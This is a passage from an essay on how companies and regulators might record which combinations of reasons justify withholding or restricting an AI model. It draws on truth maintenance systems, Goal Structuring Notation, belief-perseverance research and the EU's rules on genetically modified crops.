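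An inability argument is the claim that a model is safe because it isn't capable of causing serious harm. A developer that has relied entirely on low scores in tests of dangerous capabilities has no safety case left once the scores rise. A developer that has also limited what the model learned and restricted who can use it may still have part of a case.

Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which people write a safety case to approve a decision they have already made. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) write in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that a review identified this problem after Britain's Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Feakins and colleagues report a similar concern from Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases for AI have bad effects on people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply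 that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development.

It is hard to say who is right, because even older industries have little robust evidence that safety cases work as a method of regulation. Habli and colleagues support the method but acknowledge that people adopt it mainly because it seems sensible. A developer can still use a safety case to find which claims depended on a failed argument, provided that someone wrote down the connections before it failed.

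## How should a record hold several reasons for one restriction?

A restriction needs written links to its supporting reasons and evidence as much as a safety case does, because the people who imposed it may leave, forget why they did so, or keep believing in a danger after the evidence for it has been discredited.

### Why memory is not enough

*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) describes two experiments with, in total, 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. Participants tried an unfamiliar task, telling real suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters then told them how well they had done, using scores chosen at random beforehand. According to *Belief Perseverance*, a page on the website Changing Minds, a third of the participants were told they had judged 10 of 25 correctly, a third 17 and a third 24.

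The experimenters later explained that the scores meant nothing. Participants understood and accepted this, but the false scores still influenced how they rated their own ability. In the second experiment, observers who watched the task and overheard the explanation also kept their first impressions of the participants' ability. A fuller explanation, in which the experimenters described how impressions can persist after the evidence for them has been discredited, generally corrected the participants' views of themselves.

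A company's opinion of a model is very different from a student's opinion of her own talent, but a safety team that has worried for a month about a test result may well still feel that the model is dangerous after finding a bug in the test. A reviewer could warn the team about this tendency, as the experimenters did, before asking whether to keep the restriction.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman concluded from research of this kind that people do not keep track of the reasons for their beliefs. In his 1986 book *Change in View*, he argued that they should not try. According to Feldman's (1989) review, Harman thought it would clutter their minds with information they don't need. In Harman's view, people should give up a belief only when they positively believe that their reasons for it are no good.

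Feldman agreed that people can forget a reason and still be justified, but only if they have acquired another one. For example, he could not remember how he learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right and that nobody had recently corrected him on this one. If he believed next Sunday would be sunny but had neither a forecast nor a record of being right about such things, his belief would be unjustified.

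Staff who inherit a restriction may similarly trust it because their predecessors were careful. That is a fair reason when the facts change slowly, but facts about AI models change faster. Anthropic's view of its safeguards for Mythos-class models, for example, changed within about two months. Keeping the reasons also creates less clutter for a company than for a person, because a company can store them in a file.

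### Programs that store their reasons

In the 1970s, AI researchers began writing programs that keep track of the reasons for beliefs. Jon Doyle described one of them, a *truth maintenance system*, in 1979. It works alongside a second program that does the reasoning, and records what that program based each conclusion on. Doyle (1992) explains in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* that the system keeps a belief as long as an independent justification remains, and abandons it after losing the last one.

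Each stored reason lists the entries that must be "in" (believed), the entries that must be "out" (not believed), and the conclusion that follows if they are. For example, "withhold the model" might follow if "the filters are weak" is in and "anyone can download an equally capable model" is out. When somebody changes an entry, the system traces the stored links and updates every conclusion that depends on it.

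The support for a conclusion must not be circular. Suppose a ministry bans a chatbot because parliament has banned it, and parliament keeps its ban because the ministry has one. Each can cite a reason, but neither ban has independent support, so a truth maintenance system would mark both conclusions as out.

An entry marked "out" may still be true, just as a restriction may still have been right after its reason lapses. The system also does not represent what its entries mean. It can record that a conclusion depends on the filters being weak, but people have to enter whether they are.

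Harman thought beliefs should persist by default, and Doyle showed how to store that default as a reason. His system keeps a belief as long as it does not currently hold that somebody has directly challenged it. Institutions often keep restrictions on this basis. California's cloning committee came close to doing so when it put the burden on those who wanted a change. An institution can reasonably record such a default, but the record should make clear that nothing else supports the restriction and that a single serious challenge is enough to reopen the question.

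Another philosopher, Peter Gärdenfors, objected that keeping track of the sources of beliefs takes far more work than it is worth, because people seldom have to withdraw a justification. He preferred to rank beliefs by how reluctant a person would be to give them up. Doyle replied that a ranking that captured the same information would probably take at least as much work to update. A simpler reply for AI restrictions is that a company has only a few of them, and the reasons for them change every few months.

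In Doyle's original system, an entry was either in or out, so the system could examine only one consistent set of beliefs at a time. This frustrated Johan de Kleer, who was writing programs to find faults in electronic circuits and needed to compare rival explanations. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a system that labels each conclusion with all the sets of assumptions that would support it. In one example, a conclusion holds if A and B are both true, or if C is true, or if E is true. Its label is {A, B}, {C}, {E}.

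De Kleer's system keeps each set of assumptions as small as possible, so if {C} is enough by itself, it leaves out {C, D}. It also records which assumptions contradict each other, so that no conclusion can rest on them together. A record like that could have flagged the conflict in February 2026, when the Defense Secretary threatened to treat Anthropic both as essential to national security and as a risk to it.

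### A model withheld for three reasons

Suppose a company is withholding a model and has three concerns:

- **C:** its filters for cyberattack requests are weak.
- **B:** its filters for biology requests are weak.
- **M:** its monitoring may be too slow to contain misuse.

The company thinks C is enough to justify withholding the model, because an attacker could do serious damage within minutes. B is not enough alone, because making a weapon takes so long that good monitoring would probably catch the user first. M is not enough alone either, since slow monitoring matters less if the filters block the dangerous answers. But B and M together would let someone get dangerous help and keep getting it, so the company would withhold the model if both were true.

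In de Kleer's notation, the record is {C}, {B, M}. In logical notation, with $R$ for "the restriction is justified", $\lor$ for "or" and $\land$ for "and", it is

$$R = C \lor (B \land M)$$

The company fixes the cyber filters first, so C lapses. The restriction is still justified because {B, M} remains. The company then fixes the biology filters, so B lapses too. The monitoring is still as slow as before, but M alone was never enough, so the restriction is no longer justified.

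The table compares this record with two simpler ones. In the first, the company recorded only C. In the second, it listed all three concerns without saying how they combine, and it keeps the restriction until it has dealt with all of them.

| What the company has fixed | Only C recorded | All three in a plain list | {C}, {B, M} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Cyber filters | Lift | Keep | Keep |
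| Cyber and biology filters | Lift | Keep | Lift |
| Cyber filters and monitoring | Lift | Keep | Lift |
| All three | Lift | Keep until M, B and C are all struck off, then lift | Lift |

If the company had published only C, it would have had to either lift the restriction at the first step, while people could still get dangerous help with biology, or add B and M afterwards and be suspected of inventing them. With the plain list, the restriction outlasts its justification, because M stays on the list after the biology filters work. The company therefore has to record not only its reasons but also which of them would justify the restriction without the others.

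A lapsed reason can also come back. If somebody finds a new way around the biology filters a month later, B becomes true again, and {B, M} again justifies the restriction. De Kleer's system keeps conclusions that have lost their support, because later information may restore that support. A company should likewise mark a reason as lapsed and leave it in the record.

Three concerns can combine in eight ways, counting the case in which none holds, and six can combine in 64, which is more than any committee will discuss. The committee can instead ask whether each concern alone is enough to justify the restriction, set aside those that are, and then try pairs of the others. In the example, four questions are enough: C alone, B alone, M alone, and B with M. This is close to the same-decision test that courts apply, except that the company answers before anyone has a reason to slant the answer.

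Members of a group may disagree about which reasons justify a restriction. The California cloning committee could have recorded {danger to the child} with twelve votes, and each other set of reasons with the number of members who supported it. The legislature would then have known in advance whether a majority supported any second reason.

Some real restrictions are easy to write this way. QEMU's ban on AI-written code has one set of reasons, {copyright}. Gentoo's has three, {copyright}, {quality} and {ethics}, if its council meant that each concern was enough on its own. The sets for OpenAI's decision to hide o1's reasoning include {monitoring, worry about what users would see} and perhaps {competitive advantage}.

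### What the record should contain

For each reason, a company could fill in seven fields: the claim, the evidence for it, whether the reason is sufficient alone, any assumptions it shares with other reasons, an owner, a retirement condition and a review date. A *retirement condition* is a test, written in advance, for deciding when a reason no longer counts.

The record needs a separate field for shared assumptions because two reasons can fail together. If the company tested both sets of filters with the same unrealistic requests, discovering this could undermine B and C at once. The second reason then offers much less protection than it seems to, as with two legs of a safety case that share an assumption.

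The owner is a named person who must say, on the review date, whether the claim is still true. Without an owner, a restriction can stay in place because everybody assumes someone else knows what it is for.

The retirement condition is probably the hardest field to fill in honestly. A company will be tempted to write "when the filters are good enough", which lets it decide later what it meant. A numerical threshold is better, but some reasons don't have one. No test can rule out a hidden backdoor in a Chinese model, so an agency that bans the model for that reason should write "none known" and explain that it expects the ban to last. Amodei's objection to mass domestic surveillance rests on values, so no engineering result would retire it. An outsider who reads "none" knows that building a better filter won't lift the restriction.

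### Drawing the record in Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers already have a standard way to draw arguments like these, called Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Researchers at the University of York developed it in the early 1990s, and many safety cases use it. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six main elements. A *goal* is a claim, and a *solution* is a reference to evidence. A *strategy* explains how lower goals support the one above. *Context* gives a claim's scope or defines its terms. An *assumption* is a statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and a *justification* explains why the author chose a claim or approach.

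The top goal of a safety case might be "the model is acceptably safe to release". For a restriction, it would be "withholding the model is justified". The table shows where each field would go, with invented entries for reason B.

| Field | Entry for B | Place in GSN |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The biology filters let too many dangerous requests through | Goal |
| Evidence | March test: the model answered 14 of 200 dangerous requests | Solution |
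| Sufficiency | Justifies withholding the model only together with M | Strategy, with a justification |
| Shared assumptions | The test requests resemble those of real attackers; C depends on this too | Assumption |
| Owner | Head of biosecurity | Separate table, under the goal's identifier |
| Retirement condition | No more than 1 answer per 200 requests in two outside tests in a row | Undeveloped goal that challenges the claim |
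| Review date | September 1 | Separate table, under the goal's identifier |

The safest way to record alternative reasons is to draw two diagrams with the same top goal, one supported by C and the other by B and M. The shared assumption about the test requests has to appear in both. If one diagram has two strategies under the same goal, readers who follow the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's rules will conclude that the goal needs both lines of argument. If C were under one strategy and B and M under the other, they would therefore think that the restriction depends on all three concerns, and that fixing the cyber filters ends it.

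GSN also uses a dashed arrow to show that a claim or a piece of evidence challenges part of the argument, and a cross to show that the challenge has succeeded. The author leaves the defeated part in the diagram so readers can see which reasons a restriction has lost. The author can draw a retirement condition as a challenge before there is any evidence for it. In the example, the challenging goal would be "the biology filters have passed two outside tests". The author would mark it with a hollow diamond, which means that nobody has developed the argument yet, and attach the test results if they arrive.

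The standard warns authors to aim a challenge at the right part of the argument. People can easily attack sound evidence when the real problem is the inference drawn from it. In the dispute over Fable 5, for example, there was no point in denying that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak. Anthropic used its comparison with weaker models to challenge the step from "there is a jailbreak" to "Anthropic should withdraw the model", and its new classifier to challenge the claim that the jailbreak still worked. On a diagram, officials could have marked which challenge they accepted.

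Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) make a related distinction in their safety-case templates for autonomous systems. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, and an *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt the support for it. A test in which the biology filters block nearly everything rebuts B. Learning that the March testers used an old version of the filters only undercuts B, because the new version may be just as weak. In that case, the company should test again before it crosses B off.

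### Which parts are new?

Much of this is already done. Safety engineers record claims, evidence, assumptions and doubts. Bloomfield and colleagues also use *side claims*, which explain why lower claims are enough to support the one above. They note that people often leave these out of outlines for brevity. Adelard, a British safety consultancy, sells software that links each claim to its evidence and tracks changes in that evidence. Corporate risk registers list owners and review dates, and sunset clauses make legislators reconsider a law.

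These tools can be adapted to argue for withholding something and to record which sets of reasons are sufficient. That calls for some caution, because such a record resembles the "risk cases" that industry authorities rejected for other technologies. But it is more modest, since it only has to explain one decision and would not replace a safety case or set out every danger.

Anthropic published part of such a record for its three restrictions in November 2026, and OpenAI did the same for o1's hidden reasoning, but neither said which reasons would have been enough alone. Gentoo's volunteers came closer to doing so by saying that a tool would have to avoid all of their concerns.

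A small project does not need diagrams. Its team could write three sentences stating what worries them, which of those worries would be enough on their own to justify the restriction, and what would change their minds.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Some institutions cannot give all their reasons because the law recognizes only one kind. The European Union, for example, approved genetically modified crops for cultivation in every member country at once, after scientists had assessed the risks to health and the environment. A government that wanted to ban an approved crop had to produce new scientific evidence of a risk.

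Several governments banned MON 810, an insect-resistant maize made by Monsanto, and cited such evidence. The EU's food safety agency repeatedly found that the evidence did not support the bans. Many of these countries had other reasons to object, such as their farmers' wish to sell produce free of modified material, but those reasons could not justify a ban. A government with a sincere economic objection therefore had to express it as a claim about biology or drop it, though this does not prove that the safety claims were pretexts.

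The EU changed the rules with Directive 2015/412. A government may now ban an approved crop on "compelling grounds" that include:

- environmental policy objectives;
- town and country planning;
- land use;
- social and economic effects;
- keeping modified material out of other products;
- agricultural policy objectives;
- public policy.

The ban must be proportionate and must not discriminate, and its grounds may not conflict with the scientific risk assessment. The government must also send a draft of the ban, with its grounds, to the European Commission and wait 75 days before adopting it. These rules prevent a government from using the new grounds to repeat a safety claim that the scientists have rejected, and they give others a chance to comment on its reasons.

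The directive lets governments use the grounds singly or in combination, except for public policy, which they can use only alongside another ground because it is the vaguest on the list and the easiest to abuse. A company could apply the same rule to reasons such as "reputation" or "public trust".

The directive widened the range of reasons that governments could give, but it has a large gap as a precedent for candor because it also lets them avoid giving any. Before it has to state its grounds, a government can ask the company that makes the crop to exclude its territory from the approval. In 2015, 17 countries and parts of two others did so for crops that the EU had already approved or was considering. The companies did not object, so none of those governments had to put its grounds on record.

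Critics said the FDA could consider only safety when it dealt with cloning. An American agency with that limit is in much the same position as European governments were before 2015. Congress could give the agency a longer list of permitted grounds, but to improve the record, Congress would also have to require the agency to use the list.

### Would a fuller record make restrictions harder to end?

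Someone who wants access to a restricted model has grounds to dislike a long list of reasons, because the restriction can stand as long as any sufficient reason remains. Suppose that each of five reasons is sufficient alone and has a 50 percent chance of lapsing within a year, independently of the others. The chance that all five lapse within the year is $0.5^5$, or about 3 percent, compared with 50 percent for a single reason.

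If all five reasons are good, the restriction ought to last that long. The problem is padding the list, which Weaver's study suggests many people are tempted to do. De Kleer's rule about minimal sets removes some of the padding, because a concern that is not part of any sufficient set has no effect on when the restriction ends, however alarming it sounds. The company can still mention such a concern as one it noted but did not rely on, as the Czech cybersecurity agency did with censorship in DeepSeek's models.

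Expiry dates would remove more outdated reasons. A reason should lapse automatically unless its owner renews it with current evidence by its review date. People who want to keep the restriction would then have to keep justifying it. This would have made it harder for the Commerce Department to leave an abandoned chip rule in the regulations for 18 months, as it did.

A company could still write down five reasons with retirement conditions that nobody will ever meet. But customers could see from the record that the restriction was effectively permanent, and they could dispute the conditions immediately instead of waiting for the company to move from one reason to the next.

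A second worry is that weak reasons make strong ones less persuasive. Experiments on dilution give this only mixed support, and they concern what people hear in an advertisement or an appeal. A company can put its strongest reason in the announcement and link to the full record, but it should also mention in the announcement that there are other sufficient reasons. Otherwise, most people will know of only one, and the restriction will seem to have lost its justification when that reason lapses.

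### Reasons that are dangerous to publish

If the company publishes B, attackers learn that the biology filters are weak. This matters little while the company withholds the model entirely, because attackers cannot reach the filters, but it matters much more once the company releases the model to some users or narrows the restriction.

The company could put the details in a confidential annex. For B, the annex would hold the test results and the requests that got through, while the public part might read: "A biological misuse concern, sufficient only with another recorded concern; an outside evaluator has seen the evidence." GSN already allows something similar, since an author can divide a large argument into modules and publish an *interface*, which lists the claims that other people may rely on without revealing the argument behind them.

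Outsiders would also want to know that the annex existed before the public reason lapsed. A company can prove this without revealing the annex's contents by publishing a *hash* of the document on the day it imposes the restriction. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string under a good modern method. If the company later releases the annex, anyone can check that its hash matches the published one. The company should add random text to the file before calculating the hash, since outsiders could otherwise discover the contents of a short document by guessing until the strings matched. It should also register only one annex per restriction, so that it can't prepare several with different reasons and later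 reveal the most convenient one.

A hash proves when somebody wrote a reason down, but not that the reason was true or influenced the decision. An evaluator therefore still has to read the annex when the reason is recorded, not only when a dispute begins.

Legal risk is harder to deal with. If a company records that its monitoring is slow and later releases the model anyway, a victim's lawyers will quote the record to show that the company knew. The company's own lawyers may therefore advise staff to write as little as possible. Keeping the annex secret does not fully solve the problem, because a court may order the company to produce it. The company can reply to its lawyers that a dated entry explaining how it dealt with a concern will sometimes help its defense, and that emails about the same concern probably exist anyway. Still, some companies will decide the risk is too great. A regulator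 that wanted these records might have to limit how plaintiffs could use them, which would disadvantage victims.

### Late additions and missing reasons

New reasons will turn up after a company has imposed a restriction, and the company should be free to add them to the record. It should date each entry. If it adds a reason after another has weakened, it should note that, along with whether staff have learned something new, are disclosing something they already knew, or have changed their minds about how much a known fact matters.

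Reasons added late deserve different amounts of trust. The concern about biology that Anthropic added in June 2026 came with a new test result, so it would count as new. A problem that a company's staff had known about for a year would deserve more suspicion. The short extension that gives outsiders time to contest a late reason could start on the date the reason is entered in the record.

The record also needs to include the date when a reason is removed. If the Commerce Department had kept such a record, it could not have silently dropped human rights from its reasons for restricting chip sales to China, because an official would have had to mark that reason as lapsed or insufficient.

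None of this forces anyone to tell the truth. If Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had filled in a form about the census question, he would presumably have written that he wanted to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. A neat form might even have made that explanation look more respectable, which is the danger Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety".

However, a false entry is harder to maintain over time if its author also had to state what would end the restriction. Suppose a company withholds a model to protect its lead over a rival but records only C, along with a retirement condition for C. If the cyber filters later meet that condition, the company must release the model, add a new reason suspiciously late, or keep the restriction with nothing in the record to support it. Its commercial motive might never be discovered, but everyone could see that C was not the only reason.

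If the company could quietly revise the condition, it could avoid lifting the restriction. It should therefore publish the condition when it imposes the restriction, keep the old wording visible after any change, and let somebody outside the company decide whether the filters have met it. It should also promise to end the restriction by a fixed date after the last sufficient set lapses, unless it has added a new reason that outsiders can examine.
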